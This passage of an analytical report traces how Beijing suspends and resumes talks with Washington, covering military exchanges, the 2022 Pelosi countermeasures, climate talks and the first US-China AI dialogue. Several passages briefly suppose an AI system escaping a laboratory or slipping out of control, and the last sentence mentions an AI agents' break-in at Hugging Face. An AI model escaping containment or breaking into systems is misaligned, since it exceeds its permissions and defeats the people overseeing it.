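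On 3 October 2008 the administration notified Congress of a much larger arms package, worth about $6.5 billion. The PLA suspended some of its exchanges with the Pentagon, and Beijing also halted talks on the spread of weapons. David Sedney, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, visited Beijing in December but failed to restart the military exchanges. He returned on 27 February 2009, five weeks after Barack Obama took office, and held what he called his best talks there ever. The freeze had lasted just under five months. Washington had not withdrawn any of the weapons, and the Chinese officers repeated their objections to the sales.

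The reopened talks did not prevent confrontations at sea. Within a week, Chinese ships and aircraft harassed two unarmed American surveillance vessels, the *Victorious* in the Yellow Sea and the *Impeccable* south of Hainan, and came close to collision. The telephone link had existed for a year, but Defence Secretary Robert Gates told reporters he had not used it.

Obama notified Congress of no major arms sales to Taiwan in 2009, then of five, worth about $6.4 billion in total, on 29 January 2010. The next day Beijing announced that it would postpone some military exchanges and deputy ministers' meetings on arms control, that it would impose sanctions on the American companies involved, and that the sales would affect its cooperation on international problems. Beijing had not publicly threatened such sanctions before, but it would often do so again.

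It is harder to say how much Beijing cut. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said three weeks later that he knew of no ongoing military activity that had been called off. The carrier *Nimitz* docked in Hong Kong in February. The clearest snub came in June, when the PLA declined to receive Gates, who was already in Asia for a conference. Most people blamed the arms sales, but the Congressional Research Service points to a second possible reason. South Korea had just announced that a North Korean attack had sunk one of its warships, and Beijing, which was supporting Pyongyang, may have used Taiwan as an excuse.

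In September the PLA said it wanted to resume all exchanges, and the MMCA meeting in Honolulu followed in October, eight and a half months after the protest began. Gates arrived in Beijing on 9 January 2011. China had invited him partly to improve the atmosphere for President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington ten days later.

After Obama notified Congress of another set of arms sales to Taiwan in September 2011, the PLA postponed a visit by the American commander in the Pacific, a joint anti-piracy drill and a tour by the US Army Band. It still hosted the annual defence talks in Beijing on 7 December, eleven weeks after the notification.

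### Pelosi's visit and the eight countermeasures

Nancy Pelosi arrived in Taipei on 2 August 2022 and left the next day. She was the first Speaker of the House to visit since Newt Gingrich in 1997, and she presented the trip as support for a democracy under threat. President Joe Biden had told reporters in July that the military thought the trip was "not a good idea right now", but his officials said that a president cannot tell the Speaker where to travel, that Gingrich had set a precedent, and that the one-China policy had not changed.

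On 4 August the PLA began live-fire drills in zones around Taiwan and launched ballistic missiles, some of them over the island. Japan said five had landed in its exclusive economic zone. Beijing replied that no such zone existed there because the two countries had never agreed on a boundary. The PLA had announced that the drills would end on 7 August but continued them for several more days.

On 5 August Beijing turned to the talks. The list in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) has eight items. Beijing cancelled three sets of military meetings:

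1. talks between theatre commanders, the officers in charge of the forces that face each other in the region;
2. the Defence Policy Coordination Talks, a regular meeting of defence officials below ministerial rank;
3. meetings under the MMCA.

It suspended five areas of cooperation or discussion:

4. the return of illegal immigrants;
5. legal assistance in criminal cases;
6. work against transnational crime;
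7. work against illegal drugs;
8. talks on climate change.

*PRC actions in response to Speaker Pelosi's visit to Taiwan* (China Aerospace Studies Institute, 2022) prints the Chinese text beside an English translation. The Chinese also uses two verbs, one for "cancel" and one for "suspend". In each military item Beijing cancelled a call or a meeting, so it did not withdraw from the MMCA itself and could resume meetings under it by setting a date, even though "cancel" sounds more final than "suspend". Beijing also lost little by cancelling the call between theatre commanders, the first item on the list. Admiral John Aquilino, then the American commander in the region, said in 2023 that the Chinese theatre commanders had never accepted his requests for a call.

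The same day, the ministry announced separate sanctions on Pelosi and her immediate family but did not say what they were, Hong Kong Free Press reported.

Hua Chunying, the ministry's spokeswoman, gave Beijing's reasons that evening (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying's Regular Press Conference on August 5, 2022*, 2022). She said the visit was a grave provocation that upgraded official dealings between Washington and Taipei and violated the one-China principle. Beijing had warned Washington repeatedly, she said, and its measures were "necessary as a warning to the provocateurs". She asked how Americans would react if a state seceded and a foreign power armed it. She said Washington should immediately stop hollowing out the one-China principle, upgrading its exchanges with Taiwan and selling it weapons.

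The White House accused Beijing of overreacting and of using the visit as a pretext for military activity it already wanted to carry out. Its spokesman, John Kirby, called the cuts irresponsible because the military talks existed to prevent miscalculation. He noted, however, that the most senior officers and officials could still speak to each other. Washington had postponed a long-planned intercontinental missile test to avoid adding to the tension. Asked whether the postponement was responsible behaviour, Hua answered that a responsible country would have stopped Pelosi from going.

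### The balloon and the sanctioned minister

Kirby was right for a few months. Biden and Xi met in Bali on 14 November 2022 and agreed to let the climate talks resume. On 22 November Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia, but the three military meetings stayed cancelled.

At the end of January 2023 a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it carried surveillance equipment, while Beijing called it a civilian weather craft blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed an imminent trip to Beijing, so in this episode Washington was the first to call off a meeting. On 4 February a US fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. The Pentagon said that Austin immediately asked for a secure call with Wei and that China declined. China's defence ministry confirmed the refusal a few days later, saying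 that the shooting had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

A secure line between the two defence ministries had been in place for fifteen years and worked. The obstacle was that the PLA treats a call as a favour granted when relations allow it, while the Pentagon most wants one when relations are worst. The same problem had arisen in 2001, when Prueher's calls went unanswered.

The next dispute concerned sanctions on Li Shangfu. The Trump administration had imposed them in September 2018, when Li headed the PLA's procurement department, over purchases of Russian fighter aircraft and air defence missiles. Beijing protested at the time by recalling its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponing talks between the two general staffs. In March 2023 it made Li defence minister. When the Pentagon proposed that he and Austin meet at a conference in Singapore in June,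 Beijing refused unless Washington lifted the sanctions. American officials replied, correctly, that the sanctions did not legally prevent a meeting, and said they had no plans to lift them. The two ministers shook hands at a dinner but did not hold talks. Li disappeared from public view in late August, and Beijing dismissed him in October. Three weeks later, in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military communication.

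Beijing's condition was thus never met, because Li lost his job first. Pelosi's visit explains only part of the silence from August 2022. Beijing cancelled the three meetings because of the visit and never said that the reason had lapsed. But Wei met Austin after the visit, and the refusals between ministers began only after the balloon. Some of the reluctance was older than either event. In May 2023 the Pentagon said that Beijing had declined or ignored more than a dozen requests for talks between senior leaders since 2021. The last MMCA meeting before the break was in December 2021, according to the Institute of Regional Studies, and the next was in April 2024. The suspension covered the last twenty of those twenty-eight months.

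### What Beijing cuts, for how long and at what price

Every round of suspensions since 1995 has included military meetings. In 1999 the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research institute, offered a reason. Chinese leaders, it said, see the military relationship as political and want agreement on strategy before lower-ranking officers start practical work. Americans start with working contacts and expect those to build trust. Similarly, Chen Zhou, a Chinese military researcher, said in 2011 that the PLA saw trust as the condition for transparency. By that reasoning, holding a safety meeting after an arms sale would make no sense, because the sale destroys the trust the meeting depends on.

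The civilian subjects on which Beijing has halted talks are mostly ones where Washington was asking for help. In 1995 Washington wanted China to restrain its missile exports. In 2022 it wanted China to take back deported citizens and control the chemicals that Mexican gangs use to make fentanyl. Trade, the largest part of the relationship, was not among the eight items Beijing listed that year. Beijing has also continued small, useful exchanges that draw little notice outside the two bureaucracies. A Pentagon health official visited China in March 1996, while China was launching missiles near Taiwan, to arrange cooperation between military doctors. In April 2010 another official went to Beijing to discuss the remains of Americans missing from the Korean War. An AI channel that Washington has announced at a presidential summit, under a grand name, is more conspicuous than either of these exchanges.

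American and Chinese leaders have kept meeting, or have resumed meeting sooner than their military officers. Beijing's treatment of Taipei has varied. It broke off talks with Taipei in 1995, when it thought President Lee Teng-hui was moving towards independence. But in June 2010, the same month it refused to receive US Defense Secretary Robert Gates, it signed a trade agreement with a Taiwanese government it liked.

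Beijing's suspensions have grown longer, though not steadily. Military talks resumed after about five months in 2009 and eight and a half in 2010, and the 2011 protest did not stop the annual defence talks. After August 2022, policy talks between the two defence departments resumed after seventeen months, the MMCA talks after twenty, and the theatre commanders' call after about two years. This is partly because arms sales were a familiar grievance by 2011, whereas Beijing considered the Speaker's visit a new kind of offence and wanted to prevent another.

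Beijing has usually asked for much more than it could expect to get. In October 2009 General Xu Caihou, then the PLA's second-highest officer, gave Gates a list of four "obstacles" to better military relations: arms sales to Taiwan, American surveillance off the Chinese coast, a 1999 law that limits what the PLA may see on visits, and the Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power. Washington removed none of them. Critics in Congress suspected that Beijing's pressure had nevertheless made Washington more restrained, and pointed to Obama's 2011 decision to upgrade Taiwan's old F-16 fighters instead of selling it the new ones it had requested. Obama's officials denied this.

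Beijing has generally resumed talks when it wanted something else, above all a successful meeting between leaders. It hosted Gates in 2011 ahead of Hu's state visit, and talks resumed in 2023 after Xi's trip to California. Just before Gates's visit, Michael Schiffer, a Pentagon official, argued that neither side should use military contacts as a reward or a punishment, though Beijing was using them as both at the time.

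## Climate talks between Washington and Beijing, 2021–2023

Climate change was last on the list of talks that Beijing halted in August 2022, but it is the closest precedent for AI. Emissions from either country harm both, as a runaway AI system might. For the eighteen months before the halt, American officials had tried to keep climate separate from the two countries' other disputes, while Chinese officials told them this was not possible.

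### The oasis and the desert

On 27 January 2021, a week after Joe Biden took office, a reporter asked his climate envoy, John Kerry, how he would persuade China to negotiate when relations were so bad. Kerry called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to find a way to "compartmentalize" (White House, 2021). He said neither country could solve the problem without the other, since China produced about 30% of the world's emissions and the United States about 15%. He also promised that American complaints about intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded" for anything on climate.

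The promise addressed Americans' fears that Kerry would make concessions to Beijing to get a deal. It also meant that China could expect nothing on other issues in return for helping on climate. Beijing replied the next day, according to The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as 'standalone issue' in U.S.-China relations* (2021). Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China was ready to cooperate on climate, but that cooperation in particular areas was tied to the whole relationship, "unlike flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill", as translated in the Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change*.

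Kerry went to Tianjin in September 2021 to negotiate with his counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, but Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke to him only by video link. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021) that Wang said on 1 September that the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would itself turn to desert "sooner or later". He told Kerry that Washington had to move first, and asked it to act on the "two lists" and "three bottom lines" that Chinese officials had given Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman in July. One of the bottom lines was that the United States must not infringe China's sovereignty, including over Taiwan.

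According to Beijing, Kerry answered that climate cooperation could create opportunities to deal with the other difficulties. *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out* gives the State Department's account, in which he told Wang that Washington wanted China to do more on climate. Wang's image of a spreading desert made the danger sound like a natural process, but Beijing could have chosen to keep discussing methane while it was angry about something else.

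### What Glasgow promised

Ten weeks later the two governments surprised the UN climate conference in Glasgow with a joint text, the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021). It gave the most space to methane, which warms the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide but stays in the air for only about a decade, so cutting it brings quick results. The governments intended to improve how they measured methane emissions, encourage joint research, and hold a meeting on methane in the first half of 2022. China intended to write a national methane plan before the next UN conference, due in November 2022. The two governments would also set up a "Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s", which would meet regularly.

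A similar group under Barack Obama had helped prepare the Paris Agreement of 2015, and Donald Trump's first administration scrapped it, according to Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit*. Nine months after Glasgow the new group had still not met, though people close to the talks expected a first session in September 2022. They said the agenda would probably cover methane, clean electricity and forests, thought to be American priorities, and action by cities, which the Chinese side had pushed for. Technical specialists were to lead the work under Kerry and Xie.

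### 103 days without formal talks

Beijing suspended the climate talks on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Dialogue Earth's *The implications of the US and China suspending climate cooperation*, by the former climate diplomat Thom Woodroofe, notes that Biden and Xi Jinping had personally endorsed their envoys' work only a week earlier. Kerry said the decision "punishes the world". Xie replied that the United States was "fully responsible", according to Caixin's *China's Climate Envoy Blames U.S. for Beijing's Decision to Halt Climate Talks* (2022). Woodroofe saw the suspension as a shift in China's approach, but Zhao and Wang had both already said publicly that climate cooperation was not protected from wider disputes between the two countries.

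It was unclear whether the order applied only to Kerry and Xie or also to researchers, according to an Associated Press report in the Deccan Herald. In the South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say*, one Chinese academic warned that tensions might spill over into unofficial work, but thought it too early to tell.

In November, at the next UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, Xie told reporters that unofficial exchanges had never stopped, according to S&P Global (2022), which cited Chinese state media. He and Kerry met at least three times in the conference's first days, once in a VIP room. Kerry called these "informal talks" and said he stood ready to negotiate. Bearak and Friedman (2022), in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*, described the encounters as the only breakthrough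 since August. Their description is hard to reconcile with Xie's claim, unless he mainly meant exchanges between researchers and others outside government.

Biden and Xi agreed to end the freeze when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, 101 days after Beijing announced it. They agreed to "empower key senior officials" to keep working on climate and several other problems (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2022). The next day Kerry and Xie talked for about 45 minutes in the Chinese delegation's offices at the climate conference (Jordans, Chan and Borenstein, *Envoys from the U.S. and China, the world's top polluters, meet*, 2022). On 16 November Kerry confirmed to CNN (2022) that the formal talks had restarted.

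By the American account, Biden made no concessions on Taiwan when he met Xi in Bali in November 2022. He told Xi that the one-China policy had not changed and objected to China's "coercive and increasingly aggressive actions" towards the island. Beijing got the leaders' first meeting in person since Biden became president. The military talks that Beijing had cancelled in August, on the same day it suspended the climate talks, did not resume for more than another year.

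### From Bali to Sunnylands

The South China Morning Post treated Kerry and Xie's virtual meeting in January 2023 as the real resumption of talks, which would put the freeze at about five months. The balloon incident followed, and Xie was also ill. According to Changemakr Asia's *US-China talks stall but survive*, he had suffered what Kerry called "something of a stroke" a month after the Egyptian conference and could not travel abroad.

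In April President Tsai Ing-wen of Taiwan met Pelosi's successor as Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, in California. Beijing did not suspend the climate talks again. Later that month Xie invited Kerry to China, as Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks* reported. Unlike Pelosi, McCarthy had not gone to Taipei, and by then there was little dialogue under way for Beijing to suspend.

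Kerry visited Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023, his first trip to China since Tianjin. He and Xie met for nearly twelve hours on one of those days. Wang, who had not changed his mind, greeted Kerry as an "old friend" and told him that climate cooperation was advancing "under the overall climate of China and the United States", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (2023). While Kerry was in the city, Xi told a national conference that China would set its own pace for cutting emissions and would "never be influenced by others", Nectar Gan reported for CNN. The visit produced no joint statement and no commitment to revive the working group, according to Asia Society's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*.

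The envoys met again from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, an estate in California. The two governments published the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023) on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. The statement came about 15 months after the suspension and two years after the Glasgow declaration. The governments agreed to put the working group into operation under the two envoys, begin technical work on methane immediately and restart a forum on energy efficiency. Each country aimed for at least five large carbon-capture projects by 2030. China confirmed that its 2035 target would cover all greenhouse gases, not only carbon dioxide.

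### What the freeze cost

The suspension's clearest effect was to delay the start of the working group by at least fourteen months, from September 2022 to November 2023, along with the planned exchanges between methane specialists. China published its methane plan in November 2023, a year after the deadline it had set itself in Glasgow. It is uncertain whether the suspension caused any of the plan's delay, since Chinese ministries were writing the plan domestically.

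Some analysts thought the suspension did little damage. Belinda Schäpe of E3G, a climate think tank, told Dialogue Earth that the two governments had made little progress together since Glasgow. Her colleague Alex Hacbarth told Climate Home News that both countries would keep cutting emissions out of national interest. In the month of the suspension, the US Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. Li Shuo, then at Greenpeace East Asia, agreed that domestic action mattered most but gave more weight to the talks. He said earlier exchanges had helped make the Paris Agreement possible and had played some part in China's decisions to aim for carbon neutrality and to stop building coal plants abroad. If he is right, a freeze would lead to fewer climate commitments years later.

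Less is known about cooperation below the national level. At Sunnylands the two sides welcomed "existing subnational cooperation" between American states, Chinese provinces and cities in both countries, so some had evidently survived the freeze, but they gave no examples. The best-known case, California Governor Gavin Newsom's climate trip to China, took place in October 2023, long after the freeze ended. In *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, Li Shuo counted the trip among the contacts that led up to the statement. He also noted that neither government had made a groundbreaking new commitment at home.

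### Whether any subject can stand alone

Many people who followed these talks concluded that disputes over Taiwan can affect any subject. Schäpe said it had not been possible to "silo" climate, and Ma Jun, who runs an environmental institute in Beijing, told the Global Times during Kerry's July visit that climate cooperation could never be isolated from the wider relationship. The events support a slightly narrower conclusion, because Beijing spared trade in 2022 and, as the working group's agenda suggests, Washington was the one asking for cooperation on climate. A dialogue that Beijing needed as much as Washington did might be safer, but the climate talks can't show whether it would be.

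The episode also supports the view that talks resume once leaders want them. The envoys were back at work within two days of the Bali summit, and the Sunnylands statement was ready just in time for the Woodside summit. But the leaders' consent was not enough to produce much progress. In the year between the summits, the balloon incident, an envoy's illness and Xi's insistence that China set its own pace left the envoys with little to show. A government can also reopen a channel to improve the mood before a summit without caring much what the talks achieve.

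### Where AI differs

American and Chinese climate negotiators had worked together for years before Pelosi flew to Taipei. They held nine bilateral sessions during the thirteen days of the Paris conference in 2015, according to Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. She told Dialogue Earth that Xie's and Kerry's teams had once met 31 times by video and four times in person within a single year. The annual UN conference also brought both delegations to the same place, so they could start talking again without either government having to invite the other. None of this prevented the suspension, but it made the restart quick. The contacts also continued after Xie and Kerry, both in their seventies, had left their posts, and new envoys led a round of climate talks on 8 and 9 May 2024. *Are U.S.-China Talks Accomplishing Anything?* (2024), from the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy,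 notes that the first government talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May. The officials there had no such history of working together.

Both governments can also see why they should cut emissions, because heatwaves and floods hit their own citizens and their companies compete to sell solar panels and electric cars. Each can therefore act alone, and a halt in talks does limited harm. With AI, each government can regulate its own laboratories, but neither can find out on its own that a system has escaped from a laboratory in the other country. A three-month pause in methane talks matters little to a problem that will last for decades, but losing an AI warning line for that long would matter a great deal if an accident happened in the meantime. Beijing therefore has a better reason to keep such a line open, provided that Chinese leaders find the danger of AI as convincing as the danger of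 floods.

AI's military value makes cooperation on it harder than cooperation on climate. Sharing a method for measuring methane leaks does not give away a weapon, but a warning about an AI system may reveal abilities that armies want for cyberattack and intelligence. Beijing might also class talks about such systems as military, and it has cut military talks in every round of suspensions.

Yaqi Li, a former researcher at several Chinese institutes, is more hopeful about joint research on AI's risks. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), he says this research has grown while cooperation between governments on AI policy has collapsed. He argues that climate cooperation depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew his support in his first term, whereas AI research cooperation needs no diplomatic agreement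 or government budget. His main example is a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing. Private foundations have paid for it since 2019, and it has held twelve rounds, through the pandemic and the Taiwan crisis of 2022. It has also produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side.

Li gives three reasons for this resilience. Both countries face the same technical risks. No established international body assesses those risks, so researchers fill the gap. The researchers also know one another across institutions. The UN General Assembly has since narrowed the gap slightly by setting up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025.

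His comparison is uneven, however, because he sets climate's official channel against AI's unofficial one. Unofficial climate exchanges also continued in 2022, if Xie was telling the truth, so the contrast may be more between governments and researchers than between climate and AI. Li also concedes that the research has little influence where it matters. For instance, nothing brings the glossary's definitions into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, and Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is speaking independently. University seminars also cannot serve as an emergency channel for warning a government that an AI system has escaped control. Li thought there might be no official AI framework while Trump was president, but Trump and Xi announced one in September 2026. It depends on their backing as much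 as Kerry's channel depended on Biden's and Xi's.

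## From chip controls to the first AI talks, 2022–2024

On 7 October 2022, nine weeks after Beijing suspended the climate talks, the US Department of Commerce cut China off from the most powerful AI chips. It tightened the rules a year later. When US and Chinese officials first met to discuss the dangers of AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation wanted to talk about the chips. Neither government mentioned Taiwan in its account of the meeting.

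### What the controls barred

Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors working on the same problem, so the speed at which they exchange data matters almost as much as the speed at which each one calculates. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, set thresholds for both. Anyone who wanted to do any of the following now needed a licence, which officials would usually refuse:

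- sell China a processor that exchanges data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scores at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power;
- supply chips for a Chinese supercomputer that can make 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations a second in a space about half the size of an Olympic swimming pool;
- supply equipment to a Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips, roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation and finer, or the denser kinds of memory chip;
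- help such a factory in other ways, if the helper is an American citizen, resident or company.

The computing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, then the standard processor for training AI, performs up to 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992. It also exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both thresholds.

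The rule also applied to chips made outside the United States if the manufacturer used American technology or tools, as every advanced chip factory does, including TSMC's in Taiwan. A Chinese company that designed its own processor above the thresholds therefore now needed Washington's permission to have TSMC make it. According to DigiTimes (2022), the restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect at once, those on American help to Chinese factories on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October.

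In its official notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the controls by arguing that advanced computing could serve weapons of mass destruction, military modernisation and human rights abuses. But three weeks before the rule came out, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim, saying that the United States' old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough. At a public briefing on 13 October, the bureau's officials linked the new controls to his statement that the country must "maintain as large of a lead as possible", according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *United States Creates New Export Controls on China for Semi-Conductor Manufacturing Technology* (2022), called the result "an effective embargo".

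The two reasons are hard to separate in practice, because the same processor can model a warhead or train a chatbot, but the difference matters for diplomacy. If Washington only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese armed forces, Beijing might offer assurances about who would use them, but nothing it could offer would satisfy Washington if the goal were the largest possible lead.

Nvidia soon worked around the rule by selling China the A800, which had the A100's computing power but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, below one of the two thresholds. On 17 October 2023 Commerce dropped the data-exchange test, so a chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence however slowly it communicated. A smaller chip scoring 1,600 or more also needed one if its score divided by its area in square millimetres was at least 5.92. This second test, of what officials call performance density, was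 meant to stop companies from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a forbidden large one. Sellers had to notify Washington before exporting certain somewhat weaker chips. The new rule also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries, to prevent resale, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the controls were meant to limit China's access to chips that could produce breakthroughs in AI with military uses. She expected to update them at least once a year, so Beijing could expect them to be a regular grievance, much like arms sales to Taiwan.

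Beijing responded mostly through trade measures. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022 and in 2023 restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. The day after the 2023 US rule, Xi Jinping announced a Chinese initiative on global AI governance, which opposed technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI hardware. Xi still met Biden in Bali five weeks after the 2022 rule and in California four weeks after the 2023 rule.

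### Two versions of Woodside

Biden and Xi met for four hours on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, south of San Francisco. The South China Morning Post had reported beforehand that they would pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and nuclear command, but they made no such pledge. In its readout, the White House said the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) used a more general phrase, listing "China-U.S. government talks on AI" among several areas in which the two sides would promote dialogue and cooperation. Xi named AI as an emerging area of common interest, alongside climate change. The Americans therefore expected talks about risks, while the Chinese text left room for any subject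 connected with AI, including restrictions on chip sales.

The American and Chinese texts nearly match on military channels. The leaders agreed to restart talks between senior officers, defence policy talks and meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement (MMCA), and to arrange calls between theatre commanders. This reversed all three military cancellations of August 2022. Only the Chinese text included the phrase "on the basis of equality and respect" to describe how communication would resume.

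Biden put fentanyl first in *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023). The two governments set up a working group on counternarcotics, which the White House said would help reduce the flow of precursor chemicals and pill presses to drug cartels. The next day, in return, the Commerce Department removed a forensic science institute run by the Chinese police from its trade blacklist, where it had been since 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. Chinese officials had long complained that the listing hindered cooperation on drugs. Agreeing to talk about fentanyl had just won them relief from one American export restriction, so they might reasonably have hoped that talks on AI would loosen others.

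The White House left Xi's words on Taiwan out of its readout, but China's foreign ministry published them. Xi called Taiwan the most important and most sensitive question in the relationship and said reunification was "unstoppable". He said the United States should honour its commitment not to support Taiwan's independence, stop arming the island and support China's peaceful reunification. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further at a press briefing the same day, urging Washington to "oppose" independence, a stronger word that American officials have avoided (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting*, 2023).

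According to the White House, Biden told Xi that the one-China policy had not changed, that the United States opposed unilateral changes to the status quo by either side, and that China should restrain its military activity around the strait. According to the Chinese version, he also said that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, which the White House left out. An American official told End and Kemp (2023) that Biden had urged Xi to respect Taiwan's coming elections. In another American account, Xi denied suggestions by some in Washington that he planned to attack Taiwan in 2027 or 2035.

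After making his demands on Taiwan, Xi complained that export controls deprived the Chinese people of their "right to development". Neither readout records him making the AI talks conditional on concessions over either issue. At a press conference that evening, a reporter asked Biden whether he still thought Xi was a dictator, and Biden said yes. China's Foreign Ministry objected to the remark but kept to the agreements.

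### Seven hours in Geneva

The AI talks took six months to arrange. Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2024. Two weeks later, Sullivan and Wang agreed in Bangkok to hold the talks in the spring. The talks took place on 14 May, six days before Lai's inauguration. Beijing could easily have postponed them in protest but did not. It waited until 23 May, three days after Lai took office, to begin two days of military drills around Taiwan.

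Technology was also a source of friction. A week before the meeting, the US Commerce Department withdrew some of the licences that let American companies sell chips to Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment. On 14 May, the day of the meeting, Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods.

The delegations met in a hotel for seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times. Tarun Chhabra, who ran technology and national security policy at the National Security Council, led the American team with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The team included officials from the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls.

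Yang Tao, the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He was a diplomat who handled relations with the United States in general, not an AI specialist, but his delegation included people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Several of these bodies write or enforce China's AI rules, so the delegation had the expertise to discuss safety. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, which limited what they could settle about weapons.

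The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive", diplomatic language for a meeting with disagreements. It said the two sides exchanged views on AI safety and managing risk, and that the Americans stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy systems. They also raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The spokeswoman who issued the statement did not explain what misuse she meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*).

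Yang's department published its version on WeChat, and Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, printed the original with an English translation. The department called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, said that both sides recognised risks as well as opportunities, and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules for AI. It also recorded a protest against American efforts to restrict China in AI. Geopolitechs translates the wording of the protest as "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the version on the Chinese government's English website, has "restrictions and repression".

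Each delegation thus used a meeting on shared dangers to complain about the other's conduct. Neither government mentioned an incident hotline or nuclear weapons in its readout, although the Japan Times reported that officials stressed a common wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Neither set a date for another meeting. Neither readout mentioned Taiwan, though the Chinese one said the talks covered other issues of concern to each side. That phrase could cover almost anything, but Beijing was willing to publish its protest over technology and published no grievance about Taiwan.

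### What participants said later

Two years later, four people who had attended gave the Los Angeles Times a gloomier account for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the American team arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese delegates quickly dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The newspaper did not give the four people's nationality, though it told the story from the American point of view. Changing the subject is a milder tactic than linkage in the strict sense, which would have meant refusing to discuss safety until Washington lifted the controls. The newspaper did not report such a refusal, and changing the subject leaves another meeting possible.

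According to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), an analysis published by a Hong Kong foundation a month after the meeting, the Chinese delegates also sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology and proposed joint AI research and development projects. American officials were unlikely to accept, since the results could have military uses. The proposal does not appear in either readout or in the four attendees' account. If it was serious, the Chinese side wanted a form of cooperation in which the two countries shared the technology as well as concern about its risks.

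The ministry's short statement is still the main Chinese account of the talks. It presents access to technology as part of AI governance, which is consistent with what Xi said at Woodside. By that reasoning, chip controls were on topic. American officials would reply that chip controls belonged in the separate consultations on export controls that the two governments had also announced.

Sullivan arranged the Geneva talks with Wang but did not attend them. He told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view any American diplomatic initiative involving limitations" on a capability as a "trap". He thought they saw extreme risks such as loss of control as abstract because Chinese companies were focused on using AI in factories and services, while American companies were racing to build systems that could match people at any intellectual task. He said Xi and Wang had been convinced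 in principle that the two countries needed some form of cooperation, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

The suspicion of a trap had some basis. Sullivan had said publicly that he wanted the largest possible lead over China, and the United States then invited China to discuss the risks of a technology in which the United States was ahead. Soviet leaders had been just as reluctant to negotiate over long-range missiles in the mid-1960s, when they were behind. It was also reasonable for the Chinese delegates to call runaway AI theoretical, since in May 2024 it largely was. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face came more than two years later.

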